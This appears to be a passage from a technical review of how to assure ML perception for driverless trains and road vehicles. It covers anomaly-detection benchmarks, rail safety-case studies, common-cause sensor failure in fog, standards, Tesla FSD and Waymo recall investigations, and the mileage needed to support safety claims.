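Researchers usually set the threshold so that the software finds 95% of anomalous pixels and misses 5%. They then report the share of normal pixels that it wrongly flags. *LARAD* (2026) compares several methods on SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC), a road benchmark with one track for large unfamiliar objects and another for small obstacles on the road, and on an older collection called RoadAnomaly. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds another result. At 5% missed pixels, the false alarms were:

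| Benchmark | Method | Normal pixels wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SMIYC, large objects | UNO | 1.98% |
| SMIYC, large objects | LARAD | 2.51% |
| SMIYC, large objects | Road-aware method | 2.89% |
| SMIYC, small obstacles | MultiShiftSeg | 0.07% |
| SMIYC, small obstacles | UEM | 0.10% |
| RoadAnomaly | UEM | 8.95% |

These small percentages can amount to more pixels than a distant person occupies. In a picture of 2 million pixels, of which a quarter shows the road, 2.51% of the road is about 12,500 pixels and 0.07% is 350. The person 607 metres from the train covered about 130. The wrongly flagged pixels may be concentrated in a few pictures or along the edges of real obstacles, so we cannot calculate a rate of false stops from these percentages.

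The 5% of missed pixels is just as hard to interpret. If a benchmark adds up pixels over all its pictures, a cow that covers 100,000 pixels counts as much as 770 distant people who cover 130 each. In a collection with 20 such cows, the software could miss all 770 people and still find 95% of anomalous pixels. For a train, engineers would need to know what share of whole objects the software misses at each distance.

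In the lidar benchmark used in *ReinSeg* (2026), only 87,499 of the 193,879,969 points across 1,960 scans belong to anomalies, or about 1 in 2,200. If the software found 95% of those and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest, about 24 of every 25 flagged points would be false alarms. The benchmark also extends only to 50 metres, and a train could stop within that distance only if it were travelling at about 25 kilometres per hour or less.

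The image collections are small too. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) lists 60 images in RoadAnomaly and 110 in the SMIYC track for large objects, 100 of them in the test set. Even if a method handled all 100 perfectly, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 3% per image. The Good–Turing estimate can show how often new kinds of object will appear, but these collections are too small to show how many of them the software would flag.

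They also make the task easier by supplying the outline of the road. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) notes that the standard scores exclude everything outside the road region, including buildings and vegetation. A vehicle in service has to find that region itself, and if it gets the boundary wrong, it may brake for a bush or miss an obstacle at the edge. The paper therefore also scores its method on whole images from a set of 1,203 frames with small road obstacles.

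*SAFe* (2026) uses a larger benchmark that separates tests in familiar surroundings from tests in new ones. It also reports the reverse measure, how many anomalous pixels the software finds when it wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. Setting the false-alarm rate first is right for a train because its operator can tolerate only so many unnecessary stops, but 5% of pixels is far above any useful limit.

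### A bicycle on the rail

There is little comparable evidence from railways. Tagiew and colleagues labelled mainly people, so their images cannot be used to measure how well a method finds unfamiliar objects. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give one example in *RailVQA*. They trained a detector on railway scenes and added labels for common obstacles such as pedestrians and vehicles. When a bicycle lay across a rail, the detector reported "No objects" for 20 frames in a row. Waiting for several frames to agree helps against false alarms, but here it would only have made the error look more certain.

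They then gave the pictures and the detector's log to a large multimodal model, a general-purpose model that takes images and text. They instructed it not to trust the log, and it found the bicycle. Such models are trained on a far greater variety of objects than any railway dataset contains, so fewer objects are unfamiliar to them. But Zhang and colleagues warn that these models need a lot of computing power and sometimes describe things that are not there. A single example cannot show how often they would find the bicycle or report one that is not there. In the wider benchmark, one large model wrote the original questions and answers, and another graded the results. People checked all the video material but only a sample of the still pictures.

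### Known and unnoticed absence

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without any fault in the equipment. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain that it sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. A child behind a parked car is a known hazard, and a type of object that nobody thought of is an unknown one. The distinction between known and unknown hazards is based on what developers know beforehand, but safety on a particular journey also depends on what the software can detect at the time.

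| Situation | What the software can notice | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves hide a signal | No signal appears at the mapped position | Treat it as red and stop |
| A parked wagon hides a person | Part of the surroundings is out of view | Slow down, or use a trackside sensor |
| An unfamiliar object lies on the track | The area may look different from normal track | Brake if the software flags it |

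The map shows where signals should be, so the software can detect that one is missing. No map lists people, and an empty track is normal, so a hidden person goes unnoticed. The software's output is the same as if nobody were there, and the train continues at full speed.

Unfamiliar objects also cause less trouble for a signal reader than for an obstacle detector. A signal reader only has to examine the signal's mapped position, and can treat anything it does not recognise there as red. Doing so wrongly causes at most one unnecessary stop per signal, while an obstacle detector can raise a false alarm in every picture.

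Software can recognise some of the gaps in its perception by keeping track of the areas it cannot see. Wang and colleagues define the hidden area as everything on the map that is neither in view nor filled by a visible object. A railway map could also record how much of the track and the ground beside it should be visible from each position. If a parked wagon or an overgrown hedge blocked the expected view, the software could slow the train without having detected anyone. Curves and bridge piers block the view permanently, so the map would have to specify a lower speed or a trackside sensor for those places in advance. Keeping track of hidden areas would not help if the software mistook an object in plain view, such as a rock the same colour as the ballast, for track.

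## Safety-case studies: how far the arguments got

The experiments on signals, obstacles and bad weather each test one part of a perception system under chosen conditions. A safety case has to connect these results to how often a whole train would fail dangerously on a real line. Researchers have tried to do this for a regional train, for freight trains and for a car in a simulator.

### Choosing a target

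European railway law gives developers three ways to justify a safety target. They can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, consider all three. They find that no industry has a generally accepted code for safety-critical machine learning, and that driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run in a protected environment.

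Developers could also compare the system with a human driver. The law allows a simplified approval if the new system's functions and interfaces are similar to those of the driver it replaces. However, Tagiew and Balaji note in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) that few measurements of driver performance exist. They published 711 measurements from controlled experiments that varied train speed, obstacle size and colour contrast.

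The target depends heavily on the measure of human performance. Assuming one human error in 1,000 hours leads to a demanding target, but Thomas and Conrad cite a study which found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. The German driverless regional train project safe.trAIn allows its system to miss 1% of obstacles. This doesn't necessarily make the system far better than a driver, because a driver may notice nearly every obstacle and still hit most of them.

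### A list of 22 concerns

The safe.trAIn project tried to show that every known weakness of machine learning was under control. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, list 22 of these weaknesses, which they call AI safety concerns. For 17 of them, they name suitable evidence:

| Concerns | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Inadequate performance requirements, documentation or transparency; untrustworthy data sources; poor understanding of the data; poor model design | Reviews and documents |
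| Biased or unrepresentative data; wrong labels; badly separated training and test data | Analysis of the data |
| Over- or underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness | Tests of the model |
| Integration, hardware and operational data problems | Established software practice, tests on the real hardware and in the field |
| Inadequate specification of the operational design domain (ODD) | A defined process for writing and maintaining it |

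Field tests can include a "shadow mode", in which the software runs on ordinary journeys without controlling the train. The project tried its methods on a case study covering only certain functions, so the table shows where suitable methods exist but does not show that a finished train has passed them all.

Zeller and Schnitzer consider an eighteenth concern, concept drift, irrelevant because they assume that obstacles will hardly change during a train's lifetime. They point out that people will not evolve in that time, but the assumption is less safe for objects that people leave on the track.

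### Turning a concern into a requirement

In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the method on one component of the train, a model that marks which image pixels belong to the track. They divide each concern into goals and write verifiable requirements for each goal, meaning statements that evidence can show to be true or false.

To deal with wrong labels, developers start with the labelling instructions. If one person marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track structure, the model learns from contradictory labels. The people who label the images therefore need a common definition and must pass a test on it. Inspectors must check more than x% of the labels. Developers also train one copy of the model on accurate labels and another on deliberately altered ones, and the two copies' scores may differ by no more than a limit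 ε. Finally, a program flags suspicious labels, which people then correct or remove.

For robustness, Schnitzer and colleagues derive six kinds of disturbance from the ODD: sensor noise, poor lighting, dirt or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partial occlusion and geometrical distortion. The requirement for each disturbance i is

score on images with disturbance i ≥ threshold for disturbance i

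Engineers must also search for weaknesses that are not on the list. Schnitzer and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks on the images because such attacks were rated very unlikely in the project's risk analysis.

They give no values for x, ε or the thresholds, which experts in safety, AI and railways have to choose for each use. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence when its effect on the whole train is unclear. No calculation links a score for track pixels to the 1% of obstacles that the train may miss, which leaves a gap in the argument.

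The score can also be high despite the errors that matter most. It is the overlap measure described earlier, applied to track pixels instead of boxes. On straight, level track, the number of track pixels beyond a given distance is inversely proportional to the square of that distance. If the track comes into view 10 metres ahead, only 1% of its pixels lie beyond 100 metres. A model that detected no track beyond 100 metres could still score 0.99, although a train at 100 kilometres per hour needs 607 metres to stop. Separate thresholds for different distances would solve this problem.

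### What the project could not resolve

Zeller and Schnitzer could not show that the remaining four concerns were under control:

| Concern | What was missing | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between synthetic and real data | Proof that results on generated images also hold for real ones | Mainly the environment, because dangerous scenes are too rare to record |
| Corner cases | A way to find them, and reliable detection of unfamiliar scenes in service | Both, because the environment produces unusual scenes and the model may handle them badly |
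| Uncertainty | The project did not address it | Both, because images can be unclear and the model's training incomplete |
| Data drift | Published monitoring methods that nobody had yet tried on this train | The environment, which changes after training |

Most of the 17 other concerns relate to the developers' own work, such as a wrong label or a poor design, which they can correct before the train enters service. The four open concerns all depend at least partly on what the train will encounter outside, and a closed environment would reduce each of them.

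Schnitzer and colleagues propose two checks for synthetic data. The model must score similarly on real and generated images, and its artificial neurons must show similar activity on both. These checks need real images, but engineers generate images because there are hardly any real ones of dangerous scenes.

The open concerns also weaken the evidence for some of the other concerns. Robustness tests use real images altered to imitate fog or poor light, so they are convincing only if the altered images are realistic. The evidence for the ODD comes mainly from the process used to write it, and even a careful process can miss a condition.

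### A failure rate for driverless freight trains

Thomas and Conrad expect a trained component on its own to reach only a low safety level. Reaching a higher level requires adding other components, such as a second detector or a conventional checker like the one Gruteser and colleagues tested on train signs. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculated what extra detectors could achieve on freight trains running at up to 120 kilometres per hour.

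The target is at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3. The stated justification is that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. The design has three modules, each with two channels. Each channel has its own camera and processor. One uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear (three-out-of-three voting).

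In the first of the assessment's five steps, Gleirscher and colleagues draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a missed obstacle back to possible causes in the cameras, software, voting equipment, power supplies and data links.

In the second step, they estimate how often each channel misses an obstacle. They group images that the neural network processes alike into classes, then draw obstacle images at random from a large database until every class has appeared. This resembles the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of cards. They keep drawing until any class they had overlooked would very probably have appeared. For the conventional channel, each class corresponds to a path through the program.

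The third step tests whether the two channels make mistakes independently. The fourth uses a Markov model, which describes how a system moves between states at given rates, to calculate how often a whole module misses an obstacle. The fifth combines the three modules.

Their example assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them. The train meets an obstacle, or its cameras deliver degraded images, twice a day:

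hazard rate = (2 / 24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times lower than the target. The paper also gives a single-module rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the rate calculated from its figures is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The error does not affect the final result.

The second step still needs a lot of data. Finding an overlooked class that makes up one in a million obstacles takes about 3 million random images at 95% confidence, the same as under the rule of three. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that a suitable database exists, but public rail collections show few kinds of obstacle.

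The calculation also leaves out false alarms, because it considers only cases with an obstacle or degraded images. Any one of the six channels can stop the train. The KOMPAS project suggested a limit of one false stop every 10,000 hours for a whole train. If each channel produced false stops at that rate, the six together could produce one about every 1,700 hours.

### When sensors fail together

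The final figure is so low because the calculation multiplies the 4% miss rate by itself six times over. That is correct only if a miss in one channel does not make a miss in another more likely. Weather breaks this condition, as an example with three sensors shows. Suppose that each sensor misses 1% of obstacles in clear weather and 30% in fog, and that there is fog 5% of the time. The average miss rate of each sensor is

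0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0245

Cubing this average suggests that all three sensors miss the same obstacle about 1.5 times in 100,000. But at any moment, all three are in the same weather. The correct calculation cubes the miss rate for each kind of weather first and then takes the average:

0.95 × 0.01³ + 0.05 × 0.30³ ≈ 0.00135

The true joint rate is about 1.35 in 1,000, about 90 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from fog. Even this rate holds only if the sensors fail independently in the fog. If the fog hid the same obstacles from all three, they would jointly miss about 1.5% of all obstacles.

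Adding a fourth sensor of the same type would make joint misses only about three times rarer, although it would seem to make them 41 times rarer. The railway could get nearly the same improvement by replacing one of the three sensors with a radar that misses 10% of obstacles in any weather. The radar misses more obstacles on average than the sensor it replaces, but fog does not affect it. Gleirscher and colleagues likewise recommend adding radar or lidar to reduce the risk further.

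The freight train's six channels all use cameras. Suppose each channel still misses 4% of obstacles on average, but 50% of those in fog, which again occurs 5% of the time. All six would then miss about 0.8 in every 1,000 obstacles, giving a hazard rate of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 650 times the target.

Gleirscher and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the sensors can detect fog themselves. They expect successive images in fog to be identical and show no discernible shapes. When this happens, the train makes an emergency stop. This may work in dense fog. In thinner fog, nearby rails and masts remain visible while a person 300 metres away disappears, so the images would still show shapes and change as the train moved.

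The train in this example meets its target only if it runs in unrecognised fog for no more than about 40 minutes a year, so its fog monitor can miss no more than about 1 in 650 foggy periods. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 2,000 independent foggy periods without a miss. The argument depends on the monitor, which is much easier to test than the joint miss rate of the six channels. Testing that rate directly would take 2.5 million encounters with obstacles.

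The independence test that Gleirscher and colleagues use doesn't establish that two channels fail independently. For each image, they identify the pixels that led each channel to its answer, then apply a standard statistical test to see whether the two sets of pixels are related. Two channels may use different pixels, such as a person's head and legs, and still both miss the person when fog dims the whole image. Two good detectors may also use the same pixels because that is where the person is. Comparing the channels' actual misses in each kind of weather would be more direct. Gleirscher and colleagues treat different training and software as enough to make the three modules independent.

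### What the French safety authority asks for

An approving authority considers more than a calculated failure rate. Boucault and colleagues, writing from the standpoint of the French rail safety authority EPSF, explain that authorisation covers a whole vehicle or fixed installation, not a trained model alone. New equipment must not make the railway as a whole less safe. They derive four requirements for systems that include trained models.

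The first requirement is for the developer to demonstrate a level of accuracy for a stated area of use. An output counts as accurate only if it is correct and arrives in time to be useful. Boucault and colleagues leave open how to show that the training data represent the area of use and how much testing is enough.

The operator must also monitor accuracy over time, which is difficult on an open line and similar to the data-drift problem that safe.trAIn left unresolved. Boucault and colleagues ask whether the railway's existing procedure for approving changes is sufficient, and whether the certificate needs periodic review.

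After an accident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the model did. They need a recording of its input and the model in the same state as at the time of the accident, which may mean stopping all learning before the train enters service. Engineers also have to decide whether to record raw or partly processed sensor data, and how to store it securely. An open environment adds little difficulty here, since investigators work from recorded images.

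Finally, people must have the skills and tools to examine the model's output critically. Specialists with different skills can take their time doing this after an accident, but someone who must act quickly has to rely on their own training and the tools available.

Boucault and colleagues also ask which errors matter. In their smoke example, the camera system has six possible outputs, so there are 30 ways to mistake one for another. Twelve of these are confusions among humans, animals, trees and rocks, which do not change the train's reaction. The other 18 do change it, but some are much more dangerous than others. For example, if the system mistakes a person for smoke, the train accelerates towards them.

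An overall accuracy score counts all 30 errors equally. Boucault and colleagues instead want separate accuracy scores for detecting whether there is an obstacle and whether that obstacle is smoke. This simplifies the task without changing the environment, but it does not help with obstacles the camera cannot see.

### A safety case for a very narrow domain

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues restricted the environment until they could complete a safety case. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its operational design domain is a single-lane country road on a clear day, with the sun overhead and no other traffic. The car drives at no more than 70 kilometres per hour. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands upright and either stays still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

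Even this small domain led to a large safety case. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that requires 34 items of evidence, including requirements, data sets and test results.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a trained detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An out-of-distribution filter then checks the same image, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. Borg and colleagues generated images of eight human figures and five geometric shapes, and kept three of the figures and two of the shapes for the final test. That test used 208,884 images:

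| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Partly hidden pedestrians missed | No separate limit | 16% | 22% |

The detector needed the filter to meet the limit on false detections. But the filter also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, all within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent. We calculate from the published breakdown that 2,546 showed a construction worker, 203 a child and only 13 a woman in business clothes. The developers had trained the system on three adults in casual or business clothes, so the filter probably treated the worker's appearance as unfamiliar. This would be a serious fault on a railway, where maintenance staff work on the track.

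The system met its limits overall, even though it missed far more than 7% of partly hidden pedestrians. They made up only about 0.5% of the images, so they barely affected the average. The test also used many images of only three people, which limits its variety.

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians. It braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The system never braked for a geometric shape.

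The limits in the table allow many more misses than false detections. According to the project's risk analysis, a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but cannot counteract unnecessary emergency braking. A driverless train would need a much stricter limit on misses because it has no driver to brake instead.

SMIRK shows that a safety argument can be completed for a closed environment, but its environment is closed only because it is simulated. A real car would need to recognise when the sun was too low, a second pedestrian appeared or another vehicle approached, and it could use the system only when none of these conditions applied. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator provided few realistic examples of things that are not pedestrians. Zeller and Schnitzer note that even with such a restricted operational design domain, it is unclear whether the safety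 case is complete.

### Where the standards stand

No rail standard yet specifies how to certify a trained perception model. The rail software standard EN 50716, published in 2023, describes the difficulties of AI in an annex but doesn't explain how to overcome them. Some of its usual tests are of little use for neural networks. Engineers normally check that their tests have run every part of the program, but Thomas and Conrad point out that a single random image can run most of a network's code. Passing this check therefore shows almost nothing about how the network will handle other images.

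Gleirscher and colleagues found a similar problem in the signalling standard EN 50129. The standard accepts duplicate components as protection against random hardware faults, but not against mistakes a model has learned. They therefore turned to UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of autonomous products. It covers such mistakes but sets no numerical targets for safety integrity levels (SILs), and its examples and checklists focus on road vehicles.

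Peleska and colleagues argue that driverless freight trains and metros in open environments can already be certified if engineers use UL 4600 and ISO 21448 alongside the older rail standards. They think driverless high-speed passenger trains cannot feasibly be assured today, because existing obstacle detectors are reliable enough only up to 120 kilometres per hour. They describe their analysis as a thought experiment, so it does not show that a rail authority would accept this combination of standards. The claim for freight trains also depends on the assumption that the cameras fail independently.

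Road standards are more advanced. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, describes how to build a safety argument for AI in road vehicles, from choosing the type of model to verifying the finished system. But Zeller and Schnitzer note that it does not specify the AI safety requirements a system must meet. Developers who follow it still have to choose and justify their own thresholds.

Aviation standards bodies had planned to publish ED-324, also known as ARP6983, by the end of 2024. The standard would set out a process for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. Thomas and Conrad found in January 2025 that it had not yet appeared.

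Railways have begun to standardise some of what a safety case needs. In *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, Hunter and colleagues cite DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a May 2025 German specification for describing ODDs in rail transport. Thomas and Conrad also mention work on a German specification for human performance, DIN SPEC 91516, which could help set a target based on train drivers' performance.

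Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing an ODD into many small parts, each with its own requirements, training data and tests. Assessors could then trace a requirement such as "detect a person in light rain at dusk" to specific evidence. This would require many tests, since the earlier example of six conditions at four levels each gives 4,096 parts. The tests would also miss any condition that the ODD left out.

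## Evidence from vehicles and trains in service

Driverless trains and cars already carry passengers and freight, so there are records of how they perform outside tests. What a record shows about perception depends on how open the vehicles' environment is and how much of their safety relies on a trained model.

| System | Control over the environment | What the record mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
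| Driverless metro | Fences, tunnels and platform doors keep people out | Barriers and train control |
| Driverless freight line in remote country | Few people live nearby, but animals and vehicles can reach the track | Train control, and how rarely anything is in the way |
| Robotaxi in a mapped city | The street is open, but the company chooses the roads and the weather | Perception and driving within those limits |
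| Driver assistance in private cars | Owners can use it on almost any road | The software and the driver together |

H and colleagues observe that driverless metros have spread where the infrastructure is closed and controlled, but that railways have struggled to repeat this success on open main lines. They attribute this largely to differences in perception and assurance.

Freight lines in remote country have a more open environment. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless ore trains in the Pilbara, a thinly populated region of Western Australia, since 2018. A loaded ore train needs well over a kilometre to stop, so even an excellent camera would often detect an obstacle too late. Safety therefore depends mostly on few people coming near the line and on protection at level crossings. If a person stepped in front of a train once in ten years on average, a detector that missed everybody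 would still have no recorded misses in about nine years out of ten.

Roads provide better evidence about perception, because cars constantly meet people and objects.

### Driver assistance that does not notice poor visibility

Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced a runtime monitor, which the US regulator NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, meant to detect when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver.

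NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026, it began a more detailed engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses to NHTSA disclosed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

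The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents", so it would probably have made no difference in the other six. The nine incidents don't show how often the new monitor works, because they leave out cases in which a monitor warned the driver early enough to prevent a crash.

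Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles also do not give a failure rate. Many owners may seldom use FSD, and NHTSA thinks limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). A failure rate for fog or glare would also require the miles driven in those conditions.

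The letter asks how long the monitor takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. These times matter because a car at 70 miles per hour covers 31 metres a second, so a warning one second before impact comes only 31 metres from the obstacle. At that speed, a driver who needs five seconds to look up and start braking, and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, travels about 226 metres before stopping.

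NHTSA also asks which conditions the monitor cannot recognise at all. Glare can hide a stopped car so completely that FSD's output is the same as on an empty road. The driver then has no reason to intervene unless they notice the car themselves, and they have less reason to keep looking when the system usually drives well.

False alarms are a design problem because drivers may start to ignore a monitor that warns too often. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla studied how the change affected drivers' responses. It has also asked how many correct and false detections two versions of the monitor made, and whether changes that reduced unnecessary braking led to more misses. With those figures, NHTSA could judge the monitor separately from FSD's overall crash rate.

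NHTSA quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. If an operational design domain (ODD) includes every condition, a monitor has no limits to enforce.

Later crashes raise similar questions but provide weaker evidence. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, marked with cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three fatal crashes recorded in federal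 filings. Redactions in those filings make it hard for outsiders to tell what role perception played.

### Robotaxis that detect a hazard and drive on

Waymo's robotaxis combine cameras with lidar and radar, and the company decides where and when they run. Several of its recent recalls involved cars that detected a hazard, or at least responded to it at first, and then did the wrong thing.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. The flood swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in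 the city on 4 April.

Detecting the water was not enough, because its depth is not visible from the surface. On the day of the second incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places where fast roads might flood. This narrowed the ODD without improving perception. In May, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported that a full remedy was still in development and that Waymo had recalled more than 1,200 vehicles the year before, after minor crashes with obstacles in the road.

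According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise freeway ramp closure signs on six occasions in April 2026, five of them on one day, and drove into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

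Cones and closure signs are standard objects, but crews arrange them differently at each site. A freeway is normally strongly structured, but roadworks make part of it weakly structured for a night. The incidents also show why failures in a fleet are not independent: all the cars run similar software, so a layout that causes one to fail is likely to cause others to fail.

Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In one case, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions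 or injuries from these incidents.

In two other types of failure, cars lost track of an instruction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025) described Waymo cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In the second case, a car followed a police officer's signal at a junction until something briefly hid the officer, then collided with another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* adds that passing traffic blocked the view and that the other vehicle emerged from behind a large obstruction.

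A detector could score perfectly on single pictures of buses and police officers and still allow both failures, because the software also has to keep following an instruction until someone lifts it. Updating the software did not end the school-bus problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed.

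### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Despite these failures, Waymo's published crash rates are much lower than those of human drivers. Its figures to the end of June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. IIHS, the insurers' research body, made an independent comparison using about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

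| Measure | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles (Waymo's analysis) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (Waymo's analysis) | 15 | about 404 | 96% |
| Crashes per million miles (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |

The first two rows come from El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), and the third from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

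Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 55 crashes. These figures imply about three crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. At 95% confidence, three crashes are consistent with a long-run average of up to about 7.8 over that distance, which would still be 87% below the human benchmark. This calculation treats the benchmark as exact.

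Waymo calculates crash rates for human drivers from police reports and mileage in the areas where it operates, then adjusts them for unreported crashes. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives the correction for injury crashes as 32%. The correction cannot account for most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers, because the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three quarters without it. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own result, but its sample was smaller and older, so it does not verify the newer figures.

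Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* explains that the comparison excludes freeways, covers areas with practically no snow, and cannot account for every difference, such as time of day. The closed-lane incidents happened on freeways, which the comparison leaves out.

Empty cars may also lower the injury rate, because they have nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their recent miles in California. However, this does not explain the large reduction in injuries to pedestrians.

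Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human benchmark for Waymo's accident rate includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the results mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. If they are right, the results are weaker evidence that Waymo is safer than a new car with an attentive driver. But emergency braking also depends on perception, so the results are still evidence that Waymo's perception usually works on the streets where it drives.

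Infobae also mentions 797 crashes that Waymo reported to the federal government over six months. That count includes any physical contact with a vehicle, person or object, so it is not comparable with the rates in the table. IIHS's president, David Harkey, warns that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### How many miles a claim about deaths requires

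Injury crashes are common enough to compare, but deaths are much rarer. The United States has recently had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, showing that a system's rate is below this at 95% confidence requires

3 ÷ (1.2 / 100,000,000) = 250 million miles

without a death. Each death during the test increases the distance:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 per 100 million |
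|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | about 395 million |
| 2 | about 525 million |
| 3 | about 646 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are therefore only just enough if nobody died in a crash involving its cars. One death would raise the upper limit to about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human average. According to Clubic, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

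Even a system whose true death rate was half the human average could fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles and have only about a 22% chance of having none. To have about an 80% chance of showing that it was safer than human drivers, it would need to drive some 1.6 billion miles. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would take almost seven more years to reach that total.

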